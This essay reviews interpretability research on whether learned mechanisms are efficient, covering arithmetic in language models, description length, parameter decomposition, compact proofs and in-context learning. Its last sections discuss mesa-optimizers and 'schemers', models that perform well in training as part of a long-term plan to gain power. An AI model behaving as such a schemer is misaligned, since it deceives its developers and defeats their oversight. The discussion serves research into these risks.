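Adding 47 and 38 column by column takes two steps. The first adds 7 and 8 to get 15, which gives a 5 and a carry of 1, and the second adds 4, 3 and the carry to get 8. In the worst case, each further digit adds a step that depends on the previous one, because a carry can pass through every digit, as in 999 + 1. Language models such as Llama 3 read a number like 47 as a single token, so they would have to recover its digits before using this method.

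In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B use a different method. These models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They then add positions on the circles in much the same way as the small networks that learn modular addition.

Take 47 + 38. On the circle of period 10, 47 sits at 252° and 38 at 288°. These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle of period 100, the angles are 169.2° and 136.8°, which add up to 306°, the position of 85.

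Suppose the four circles have equal strength, and each raises a possible answer's logit by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position on the circle and the correct position.

| Answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 84 or 86 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 75 or 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 185 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

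The short periods easily rule out neighbouring numbers, and the long one separates answers that are ten apart. Only the position on the line can separate 85 from 185.

To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a different sum and replaced its activity at the first number with values calculated from the line and circles for the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real activity. The same kind of fit to randomly ordered numbers did not have this effect. However, the representation did worse than a generic compression of the model's activity on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

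In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two of the same models and two versions of Llama 3, and described what they found as a "bag of heuristics". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for the model to answer most prompts for a given operation. Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one of the two numbers, such as being even.

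To add 47 and 38, one group of neurons might raise the scores of all answers from 80 to 89 while another raises the scores of all answers ending in 5, so that only 85 gets a higher score from both. A real model combines many more such rules, and a single rule can be imprecise as long as the right answer gets the highest total score.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable type of rule. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. When the researchers instead removed 25 neurons per layer whose rules matched a particular prompt, Pythia-6.9B's accuracy fell to almost zero.

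The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 could be getting that information from the circle of period 10, and Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the same circles can model the inputs to individual neurons. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but think they are only part of a larger mechanism. Both papers describe many partial results that combine in parallel, and neither describes a carry passing from one column to the next.

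### Is a set of rules inefficient?

A model that doesn't use column addition may still be efficient. Column addition suits a person with a pencil, who can work on only one digit at a time. Computer chips often use extra gates to work out several carries in parallel instead of one after another. A transformer is in a similar position because it has many neurons in each layer but few layers.

Column addition also saves less in a transformer than in a program. A program can store the rule for one column and run it as many times as needed. The layers of an ordinary transformer don't share weights, so repeating the rule within one pass takes a separate copy in each layer that applies it.

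The set of rules is compact compared with memorising each sum. There are 501,501 sums of two non-negative whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000. If the 3,200 important neurons cover nearly all of them, that is about 157 sums per neuron. Raising the limit to 10,000 makes the number of sums about 100 times as large, while column addition needs only one more step. A set of rules that works for small numbers could therefore become very large for longer ones. Circles would scale better, since one more circle of period 1,000 would cover another digit.

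The solution with the fewest neurons would not necessarily be the best either. If a network stores the total s as a single number, it can give each possible answer c the logit 2cs − c², which is highest when c equals s. This needs no neurons. But when s = 85, the logit is 7,225 for 85 and 7,224 for 84, and an error of just over half a unit in s would change the answer. Circles and overlapping rules take more room but allow larger margins between neighbouring numbers.

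These arguments show that the rules could be efficient, but it is harder to show that they are. Column addition is always right, whereas on the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. Nikankin and colleagues found that when Llama3-8B answered wrongly, its neurons gave the right answer somewhat less support than usual, and that a shortage of relevant rules was not the cause.

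A fair comparison would need two mechanisms with the same accuracy on the same range of numbers. One could train a model to keep its arithmetic accuracy while using fewer neurons, much as circuit condensation reduces the number of edges. If the model stayed as accurate with a few hundred neurons instead of 3,200, the original rules would be using more neurons than necessary, whatever algorithm they implement. The answer might differ for models that read numbers one digit at a time. Nikankin and colleagues point out that human methods depend on separating digits, which the models they studied don't do.

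### How much of their depth language models use

In both addition studies, the answer appears around the middle of the model. A linear classifier could recover the right answer from Llama3-8B's activations starting at about layer 16 of 32. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention heads bring the two numbers together mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 construct the sum, and layers 19 to 27, roughly the last third of the model, mainly convert it into logits.

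*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) raised this as a general question about language models, and *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) examined it across model sizes, training methods and levels of difficulty. Effective depth is roughly the number of layers that contribute substantially to a model's output. This number stayed at about the same share of all layers in larger models. If a model with 30 layers made effective use of 20, one with 60 would use about 40 and leave about 20 underused.

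Effective depth also didn't increase on harder tasks or in models trained to write long chains of reasoning. The paper concludes that language models don't fully use their depth. Reasoning models probably get their extra sequential steps from the text they write. Each new token gives the model another pass through all its layers, so it can solve a longer problem without using more layers per pass.

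The result for harder tasks is more ambiguous. A model that did not adjust to difficulty would show the same effective depth on easy and hard problems, but a model that used shortcuts might show only a small difference. With the doubling method for automata, a problem with 10,000 steps needs only seven more rounds than one with 100. Tasks with a known minimum depth would help separate these possibilities. In graph connectivity, for example, researchers could increase the distance between two nodes and check whether layers that had contributed little begin to contribute more.

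## How short a faithful description of a mechanism can be

Measuring a decompiled program in bits instead of lines accounts for the large matrices that a single line can contain. Under the minimum description length principle from statistics, the best description of some data is the one with the smallest total length in bits, including everything a reader would need to recover the data exactly.

A full table for addition modulo 113, for example, has 12,769 answers of about 6.8 bits each (the base-2 logarithm of 113), or about 87,000 bits in total. A program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder is far shorter. If a network follows this rule but gets 20 pairs wrong, an exact description of its behaviour also has to list those exceptions. Identifying each pair takes 13.6 bits and giving the network's answer takes another 6.8, so the exceptions add about 409 bits. The description therefore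 gets longer if the rule is more complicated or less accurate.

### Paying for the dictionary

Suppose researchers split a network into 10,000 components, of which 10 are active on a given input. Naming one component takes 13.3 bits, so naming ten takes 133. Their order doesn't matter, which saves about 22 bits and leaves 111. If they had split the same network into 500 components with 40 active at a time, naming the active ones would take about 197 bits, so the larger set of components gives a shorter description of each input.

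But the reader also needs the dictionary, which states what each component is. If each entry takes 1,000 bits, the large dictionary takes 10 million bits and the small one 500,000. The large one saves 86 bits per input, so it makes the total description shorter only after about 110,000 inputs. Reporting only the number of active components leaves out the length of the dictionary.

### Splitting the weights into simple parts

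A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate, but it is needlessly long if each computation is spread over many neurons. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed splitting up the weights instead. They look for components that meet three requirements:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- Each input needs as few of them as possible.
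- Each component is as simple as possible, which means that it involves few layers and that its matrices have low rank.

A rank-one matrix reads one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. If the input has 768 numbers and the output has 3,072, describing those two directions takes 3,840 numbers, whereas describing an arbitrary matrix of that shape takes almost 2.4 million.

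The method has been tested on small networks, including the one that approximates 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. There it found a separate component for each function, even though the functions share neurons, but some components also contained part of a second function. Removing half of the components changed the output only slightly, as long as the ones for the active inputs stayed. It is less certain that 100 components make the shortest description, because the neurons concentrate on about 50 combinations of inputs.

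This first method was hard to scale up. Every component took as much memory as the whole network, and researchers had to guess in advance how many would be active. It also estimated which components mattered from gradients, which often gives poor estimates. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses rank-one pieces called subcomponents, each confined to a single matrix. Small additional networks predict how important each subcomponent is on the current input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A penalty pushes the predictions towards 0, so a subcomponent's predicted importance should stay high only if shrinking it would change the output.

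### Why the removed parts must not matter in any combination

Random removals can miss harmful combinations, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds an adversary during training to search for the partial removals that change the output most. This method, called adversarial parameter decomposition, adds a fourth requirement, that the important components should be enough whichever of the others are present.

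They justify this requirement with a spurious decomposition. It has one simple component for each training input, which gives the right output for that input when used alone and counts as important only on that input. One more component makes the total equal the network's weights. Each input needs only one component, and removing all the others at once leaves the output unchanged. But this decomposition is a lookup table, and its components have nothing to do with how the network works. It fails the stricter test because leaving in a component made for a different input will generally spoil the output.

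The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one input and a second set explains it on another, the two sets together should explain the output on both inputs.

The 2026 method also penalises one subcomponent used half the time more than two subcomponents each used a quarter of the time. Otherwise, a single rank-one subcomponent could combine two unrelated computations. Description length is another reason for the penalty, because errors in a frequently used subcomponent do damage more often, so describing that subcomponent takes more precision and therefore more bits.

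### A language model in 9,972 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embedding table. They started with 38,912 subcomponents across 24 matrices, and 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, had an importance above zero at a given token.

Naming 205 subcomponents out of 9,972 takes roughly 1,440 bits if every combination is equally likely. Describing each subcomponent takes another 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so describing all 9,972 takes between 15 and 38 million. The original matrices have 28 million weights, so the decomposition may not shorten the description of the whole model. It does shorten the description of how the model processes a single token, because the 205 subcomponents for that token take between 315,000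 and 787,000 numbers, about 1% to 3% of the original weights.

The method has an optional further stage that groups subcomponents from different matrices. A reader who already has the dictionary needs only the names of the active groups, while a reader studying one input in isolation needs the weights themselves. The method's formula for description length covers both readers, and a setting determines how much the second one counts. The formula omits the dictionary, because the dictionary has to be described only once and its length becomes negligible over a large enough dataset.

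The short description also comes with a loss of accuracy:

| What remains of the model | Loss | Share of the original training compute that reaches this loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with the less important ones shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

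The fourth row corresponds to the average of 205 subcomponents. They predict text about as well as the original model did after an eighth of its training. The subcomponents that the method scores as unimportant evidently still affect the predictions, because the loss is lower when they are left in at random strengths than when they are removed.

The adversary did much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, using a divergence that is zero when they are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, 3.84 after 80, and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would diverge by at most about 10.8, so the worst removals made the model much worse than guessing, although they affected only parts that were supposedly unnecessary.

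Full robustness may be too strict a requirement for a network in superposition. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add noise of 0.001 or −0.001 to an output. With random signs, the total is typically about 0.1. If an adversary removes only the circuits with negative noise, the total is about 5, even though no circuit matters individually. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this effect by making the adversary use the same removals on a whole batch of inputs, so it can't tailor them to the noise on a single input. The divergence of 40.2 arose under this restriction, so noise on single inputs probably doesn't fully explain it. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make the decomposition considerably more robust, but they don't know how much robustness a faithful description needs.

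Parameter decomposition was also compared with transcoders, which replace each block of neurons with a wider layer that has few active units. For the same number of active parts, parameter decomposition increased the loss less than transcoders did, under three ways of counting the parts. This advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective.

### Describing the weights is not describing the computation

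These figures all concern the weights the model uses on an input. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the description length of those weights is "merely a proxy measure" for minimising the description length of the computation. The weights determine what each neuron receives, but a full description must also include how the neuron transforms it.

Suppose one subcomponent sends a neuron the number a, another sends it b, and the neuron outputs ReLU(a + b). If a and b are always positive, the output is a + b, and one can describe the two effects separately. If a is 3 and b is −5, the output is 0, although a alone would have given 3, so the effect of a depends on b. The weights may take the same number of bits in both cases, but the second computation takes longer to explain.

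The team's circuit diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another but omit the functions that connect them, so a reader can't calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. In early tests, the subcomponents seemed to interact in simpler ways than the worst case allows, but the team considers this evidence far from definitive. The team also has no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

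### Explanations that shorten a proof

Another approach is to judge an explanation by what it helps to prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 0.9992. Each network has one attention head and no MLP layers. The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

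A proof here combines a general argument with a calculation on a particular network's weights to guarantee a minimum accuracy. Its length is roughly the number of operations in the calculation. Without any understanding of the network, one can still prove its accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million inputs.

A shorter proof uses the structure of the network. If such a network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the related sequences with four, so the proof has far fewer cases to check. An even shorter proof uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. It treats all sufficiently small numbers together and assumes the worst case for them.

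| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 141 trillion | 0.9992 |
| Check sequences of up to three different numbers | 34 million | 0.953 |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2 million | 0.702 |

Understanding the mechanism made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by about 0.05. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowered the guarantee by another 0.25. The networks' real accuracy is the same throughout. The guarantee falls because a proof has to use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, much as the adversary does in parameter decomposition.

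Judging an explanation by both the length of its proof and the strength of the guarantee penalises vague and inaccurate explanations. Some proofs assumed that attention depends only on size, and even at the same length, these generally gave better guarantees for networks where the assumption was closer to true. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation together.

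The score also depends on the proof technique. The shortest proof in the table uses an algebraic trick to bound a sum whose terms vary by different amounts. Without that trick, the guarantee falls from 0.702 to 0.349 for roughly the same number of operations, even though the network and the explanation of its algorithm are unchanged.

Small errors are a more serious obstacle. Gross and colleagues tried to separately simplify each of the four matrices that determine attention. The actual error was small, but a proof that doesn't account for how the errors combine has to allow for the worst case, and this made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, even a reliable mechanism may have no compact proof.

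### How precisely the weights need to be stated

Description length also depends on how many digits of each weight matter. Suppose the loss rises by the square of a weight's distance from its best value. The weight then has to be within 0.01 of that value to keep the extra loss below 0.0001. If the loss rises by the fourth power of the distance instead, being within 0.1 is enough. A weight with no effect on the loss can take any value.

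Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same behaviour, summarises this in a number called the local learning coefficient, λ. Near a trained network, the volume of weight settings with extra loss below ε shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ. An ordinary weight, for which the loss rises as the square of the change in the weight, contributes ½ to λ. A weight for which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes ¼, and one with no effect contributes nothing. These contributions add up if the weights affect the loss independently, but weights in neural networks often don't.

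Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect λ to description length in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They consider a code that first specifies a model and then uses it to encode n examples. For large n, the shortest length they can guarantee exceeds that of a code based on the true probabilities by about λ log n, apart from smaller terms. This excess grows with n because more examples justify specifying the weights more precisely. With a million examples, an ordinary weight adds about 10 bits, a fourth-power weight about 5, and an irrelevant one none. The proof assumes independent examples and a model that can represent the true probabilities exactly, so it doesn't directly cover language models.

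The paper therefore tests the connection on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It compares estimates of λ with how much one can compress a model before its loss rises by a set amount. Models with a higher estimated λ tended to be less compressible. For quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, the relation was nearly linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true λ of such large models, so this agreement also supports the estimates.

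λ describes the whole network near its current weights. It therefore can't show by itself which circuit is responsible for a low value, or whether a particular behaviour has a short description.

### Simple programs that are not short

*Simple versus Short* shows that error correction, like irrelevant weights, can produce a low λ. Its example is a machine that reads a program one symbol at a time and occasionally misreads one. The model's parameters are the probabilities of misreading each symbol.

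Suppose each time the machine reads a particular symbol, it has a small probability h of misreading it, and a single misreading makes the answer wrong. The chance of a wrong answer is then proportional to h, and the loss in this model is proportional to h². If the program can recover from one misreading, a wrong answer requires at least two, so the chance of a wrong answer is proportional to h² and the loss to h⁴. The symbol then contributes at most ¼ to λ instead of ½.

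One way to protect a calculation against failures is to run it three times and take a majority vote. If each run fails independently with probability 0.01, the vote fails with probability about 0.0003. But the program takes about three times as many steps and needs extra code to count the votes.

*Simple versus Short* compares programs of equal length, but the same reasoning can favour a longer program over a shorter one. If unprotected symbols contribute ½ each to λ and protected symbols contribute ¼, a program with 100 unprotected symbols has a λ of 50, and one with 150 protected symbols has a λ of 37.5. The longer program is simpler by this measure, although it may run more slowly. Its description is also shorter in the code that Urdshals and colleagues use, because its parameters need less precision. A "short description" can therefore mean a short program or one whose parameters need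 few digits, and these two criteria can favour different programs.

It isn't known whether neural networks prefer error correction for this reason. The argument is about Bayesian learning, which gives more weight to larger regions of good solutions, and researchers don't understand well how Bayesian learning relates to ordinary training. The note suggests backup heads as a possible example in transformers, although dropout could also explain them.

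### Short explanations and economical mechanisms

A mechanism can have a short description without being computationally efficient. For example, two idealised networks could add modulo 113, one using five frequencies and the other using all 56, with equal strengths in each case. Specifying which five frequencies the first network uses takes about 22 bits, whereas the second network's frequencies can be described as "all of them". The second network has the shorter description but uses more than 11 times as many frequencies.

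A computationally efficient mechanism can also lack a short explanation. The handcrafted network that memorises pairs of names has only two neurons, but there are so many ways to match 1,000 first names with 1,000 surnames that specifying an arbitrary one takes about 8,530 bits. No analysis can shorten this if the pairing has no pattern. Almost all of the description specifies the weights that assign a number to each name, rather than the comparison that the two neurons perform.

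## What efficiency can show about a learned algorithm, and how to test it

Researchers usually ask whether a mechanism is efficient because they want to draw a further conclusion, such as why training produced it, how it will handle new inputs, which of two accounts of the same network is right, or whether more capable systems will search for plans or deceive their developers. Each of these conclusions also requires an assumption about which resource is scarce, and experiments can test many of these assumptions.

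### Does training pick the cheaper mechanism?

If a network could implement either of two mechanisms and learns the one that needs less weight, the lower weight is not necessarily the reason. Training may have been unable to find the other mechanism, or the learned one may have formed sooner or reached a lower loss.

A good test needs a rival mechanism, a measurement of how much of the resource each mechanism uses at the same level of performance, and an intervention that makes the resource scarcer or changes how much of it one mechanism needs. Ungrokking comes closest to this, because removing training data reduces the weight norm needed to memorise what remains.

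*Grokking Can Be Steered* changes the learning rule instead. Its main networks have two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and learn addition modulo 31. A neuron's gradient is the set of changes to its incoming weights that would reduce the loss fastest. In ordinary training, some neurons receive much larger gradients than others. The intervention rescales the gradient of every neuron in the first hidden layer to the layer's average size without changing its direction.

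The paper measures the size of a circuit by an effective number of neurons. If aⱼ is the norm of neuron j's outgoing weights, this number is

(Σaⱼ)² / Σaⱼ²

Four neurons with equal norms count as 4 effective neurons, while four with norms of 3, 1, 0 and 0 count as 16/10, or 1.6. Of their 256 neurons, networks with ordinary training used about 154 effective neurons, and those trained with equalised gradients used about 254. Both ran the same periodic algorithm, and their training loss, margin and parameter norm differed by only a few percent. Test accuracy was 99.8% with ordinary training and 97.6% with equalised gradients. Ablating neurons to measure each one's effect on the correct logit also showed a much wider spread.

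A neuron falls out of use when its gradient is small relative to the weight decay acting on it. When the researchers rescaled only the decay, the circuit again spread over 99% of the layer. When they equalised the gradients but preserved each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay, the circuit stayed at 57%. These experiments support a causal claim about individual neurons. They don't show that training selects whole circuits for having fewer neurons, although the ordinary network alone might have suggested it.

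The same effect appeared in a language model with 30 million parameters when the optimiser added the weight penalty to the gradient, as in the main experiments. This left 24% of the units in the blocks of neurons nearly unused. Balancing the decay for each unit reduced this to 1.3% and slightly improved the model. AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient, left only 0.9% nearly unused. The number of neurons in a circuit therefore depends partly on the optimiser.

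### When a general solution fades

In-context learning is a model's ability to use examples in its prompt to do something that its weights don't already specify. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that this ability can appear during training and then disappear. Each prompt in their experiments showed eight labeled handwritten characters followed by an unlabeled ninth. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, and each class kept its label throughout training. A model could therefore copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights.

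To tell these apart, the researchers gave the models prompts that only copying can solve, with labels of 0 or 1 assigned at random. Accuracy on these prompts rose and later fell, while the training loss kept decreasing. When the researchers added a penalty on the squared weights, copying lasted for as long as they trained the models, so they inferred that copying is the solution with the lower norm.

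The inference is plausible, but nobody measured the norm of either mechanism at equal logits. If we infer that copying needs less weight because the penalty preserved it, we can't use the same result as evidence that training prefers mechanisms that need less weight. Copying still faded when the penalty applied only to the attention layers, but it lasted longer when the penalty applied to the blocks of neurons or to the image encoder. Those parts probably store the learned labels, so the penalty may have preserved copying by obstructing recall.

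The two mechanisms also didn't perform equally well. Both can reach perfect accuracy, but the loss also depends on confidence. Attention always gives some weight to the wrong examples, and Singh and colleagues (2023) suggest that this leaves copying with a slightly higher loss. If so, recall could win out without using less of any resource.

Later work makes this explanation more likely. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer that has only attention heads. Copying was replaced by a hybrid strategy, in which the model finds the label it has learned for that class in the prompt and copies it, wherever it appears. Both strategies use nearly the same heads in the second layer, and the switch between them happens in the first. Because the strategies share the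 weights of these heads, it isn't obvious how to divide the norm of those weights between them.

The researchers then changed the prompts so that one of the examples was the same image the model had to label, rather than another image of the same class. This made matching easier and so improved the performance of copying, without changing any penalty on the weights. Copying now persisted to the end of training.

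Their mathematical model of the competition doesn't penalise the overall size of the weights either. It multiplies the losses of two mechanisms, so reducing either loss reduces the product, and adds a small constant to the loss of the faster one. A further term makes it hard to keep both mechanisms. The faster mechanism develops first, and then the slower one, which can reach a lower loss, replaces it. Without the constant, the faster mechanism remains permanently.

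Even when training favors simpler solutions, it may not keep them. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on mixtures of related tasks, such as predicting the next ball drawn from one of many urns. A model can learn the particular urns it has seen, or use a general rule that estimates the contents of any urn from the draws so far. Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a trade-off in which a strategy's complexity counts against it from the start, while its advantage in loss accumulates with more data.

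As a simplified example of this trade-off, a solution that memorises the urns might take 10,000 more bits to specify than the general rule but save 0.1 bits on each sequence. Memorising would then overtake the general rule after 100,000 sequences. With twice as many urns, it might take 20,000 extra bits and save only 0.05 bits per sequence, so the switch would come after 400,000 sequences. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted and observed that this delay grows faster than the number of tasks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) gives a similar explanation for a regression task and measures complexity with the local learning coefficient.

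The general and memorising solutions may not be two separate mechanisms to compare. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that the general solution is approximately an unfinished version of the memorising one. On this account, the network builds one solution step by step, and it generalises early in training because it hasn't yet fitted the details of its training tasks.

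To test whether efficiency affects which strategy a network uses, researchers could train some networks on tasks that only copying can solve and others on tasks that only recall can solve, then compare their norms at equal loss. They could then take networks that use both strategies and train them further under different penalties. If copying needs a smaller norm, its share should grow with the penalty even when both strategies can reach the same loss. If its share depends only on how easily it can match the images, the efficiency account is wrong for this case.

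### Will a cheap mechanism generalise?

A lookup table grows with every example, so a mechanism that handles a large dataset with few resources probably implements some rule instead, though it may not be the intended one. Suppose the second number is 0 in every training example for addition modulo 113. Copying the first number then fits all the data and takes less computation than adding. We can expect an efficient mechanism to generalise only if we assume that the intended rule needs fewer resources than every shortcut that fits the same data.

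Which solution needs the least weight depends on the dataset. Varma and colleagues argue that a new training example raises the weight a solution needs only if the solution gets that example wrong. So a shortcut can remain the solution that needs the least weight no matter how large the dataset grows, as long as no example contradicts it.

Some evidence links generalisation to having less unneeded weight. *Grokking Can Be Steered* compared nine training configurations on modular addition and measured how much weight lay in directions that don't affect the training outputs. This weight shrank to averages between 5.3 and 8.5 under learning rules that led to generalisation, and stayed between 26 and 135 under rules that led only to memorising. Among runs with the same rule, however, it didn't predict which ones would generalise.

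Weight decay can also be harmful when the test inputs are longer than the training inputs. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) trained transformers and tested them on longer contexts. With weight decay, performance peaked after about 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then got worse. Without it, performance peaked at 44,000 steps before also getting worse, and the best score on a long-text recall benchmark was 55% higher. This is evidence against assuming that more pressure towards small weights always helps. The experiment doesn't measure the norm of any particular mechanism, so it doesn't prove that the lower-norm mechanism generalised less.

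An economical circuit can help a network learn a new task, but not always. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks with the smaller circuit for addition learned subtraction in about 640 epochs, while those with the larger circuit took 1,540 and untrained networks took 1,410. Much of the advantage came from neurons that addition had left nearly unused. Without them, the network with the smaller circuit took 1,204 epochs to learn subtraction. Both kinds of trained network learned multiplication more slowly than an untrained one.

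A direct test would be to train many networks to the same loss on the same data, measure how much of the chosen resource each one uses, and compare this with its accuracy on a kind of new input chosen in advance. If the networks that use less of the resource fail as often as the others, then low use of that resource does not predict accuracy on that kind of input. In a second experiment, researchers could gradually add examples that contradict a known shortcut and check whether generalisation improves when the intended rule becomes the one that fits the data using the least of that resource.

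### Is the more economical interpretation the true one?

Two interpretations of a network can fit the same behaviour equally well, and one may be shorter or involve a smaller circuit. Its simplicity is evidence that it is correct only if training favours mechanisms that are simple in the same way. That claim about training needs its own evidence, because an explanation that is easier for people to read may not describe the kind of mechanism that training favours.

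A fully trained network from Singh and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the right labels for handwritten characters on ordinary prompts. It could be finding the image in the prompt that matches the query and copying the label beside it. Or it could have memorised a label for each of the 12,800 classes and be picking out that label from the prompt. The first rule is much shorter, because the second has to include an arbitrary assignment of 12,800 different labels, which takes about 156,000 bits to list.

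Swapping the labels of the two examples in a prompt tests which interpretation is right. A network that copies the label next to the matching image will give the swapped label, while one that relies on memorised labels will give the original. Early in training the networks mostly gave the swapped label, but by the end they gave the original. The longer explanation was therefore right for the finished networks, and a preference for short explanations would have led to the wrong mechanism.

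Choosing the smallest circuit carries the same risk. Wider versions of the networks for modular addition, with 2,048 neurons in the first hidden layer, used about 332 effective neurons after ordinary training. One pruning method reduced these to between 33 and 98 while keeping 95% accuracy, and another left an average of 143. The smallest circuit gives the best upper bound on how many neurons are enough in that network, but it isn't necessarily the best description of what the intact network does. Several small circuits can pass the same test of sufficiency, as the many circuits for XOR showed.

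A short explanation of a model can be useful even if it makes no claim about the model's parts. Wurgaft and colleagues predict the outputs of their transformers almost perfectly by averaging two idealised strategies, using three fitted parameters and no access to the weights. This does not show that each transformer contains a separate circuit for each strategy. In the character task, the competing strategies shared most of their second layer.

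When two interpretations predict different results for an ablation or an unusual input, researchers should test which prediction is correct. If no possible intervention could distinguish the interpretations, they are the same account of the mechanism at that level of detail, and choosing the shorter one is harmless.

### Does economy favour internal search?

Some of the most important arguments about efficiency are about mechanisms nobody has isolated yet. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) examines when training would produce a network that itself performs a search, considering possible actions and choosing the one that scores best on some internal objective. It calls such a network a **mesa-optimizer**. The worry is that the internal objective might differ from the one the developers trained for.

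One of the paper's arguments is that compression can favour search. Suppose a network must find its way through a single maze with 10,000 junctions, each offering two directions. Listing the right turns takes 10,000 bits, while a program that can search any maze might take only 2,000. A training process that selects for short programs would therefore favour search, even though training used only one maze.

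The conclusion reverses if time is the scarce resource. The memorised route needs one lookup per junction, while the search may have to explore many dead ends. The paper accepts this and expects a penalty on description length to favour internal search and a penalty on running time to disfavour it. It also conjectures, in what it describes as speculation, that the smallest or shallowest logic circuit for a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer.

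A further argument is about the effort that training itself takes. The paper measures this effort in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of possible solutions. Suppose training has P bits to spend and the network will face N situations that each need a different solution. Spending f(x) bits on a search procedure gives the network x bits of its own in every situation, and the rest of the effort has to be divided among the situations. Each situation then receives

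(P − f(x))/N + x

If P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², the best value of x is N/2, up to the limit of what training can build. The best amount of search is therefore 1 bit for two situations and 10 bits for 20, so more varied tasks favour more internal search. The paper calls this a toy model, and the result depends on assuming that stored solutions for different situations have nothing in common.

Ordinary training doesn't clearly limit any of these resources in the way the arguments require. Weight decay penalises the norm of the weights, not program length. A standard transformer runs all its layers on every token, so a search that fits into those layers takes no extra time, and a longer search doesn't fit. Letting the model write out intermediate steps relaxes this limit, and a penalty on long answers would partly restore it. The paper also points out that gradient descent has to reach a solution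 through gradual improvements, and half of a search procedure may be useless.

Researchers could test the compression argument by training networks to solve mazes, varying the number of training mazes, the penalty on the weights and the number of steps available. After training, they could move the exit. A network that searches should find the new exit, while one that has stored a route should go to the old one. If networks start to search as the number of training mazes grows, but changing the weight penalty has no effect, that would support the argument from variety and count against weight norm as the reason they search.

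### Does economy favour deception?

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses the term "schemers" for models that perform well in training as part of a long-term plan to gain power. He discusses the argument that a schemer's goal could be very simple, because almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to behave well during training, while a model that behaves well for its own sake needs a more specific goal. In this argument, the scarce resource is the space needed to specify the goal.

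Speed, by contrast, counts against a schemer, because unlike other models it has to compute that good behaviour serves its plan and detect when this stops being true. Carlsmith allows that this may take only a little extra computation. But the effect also depends on how strongly training penalises extra computation, so even a small amount could matter.

Carlsmith also questions whether schemers and other models would perform equally well. He imagines two applicants for a job on a factory farm, one who loves animals and wants to donate the wages, and one who enjoys the work. The animal lover would probably do the job worse, because compassion affects how a person notices and handles things as well as what they want. If goals and abilities mix similarly in neural networks, a model with a simpler goal may perform worse, and comparing only the models' complexity would be misleading.

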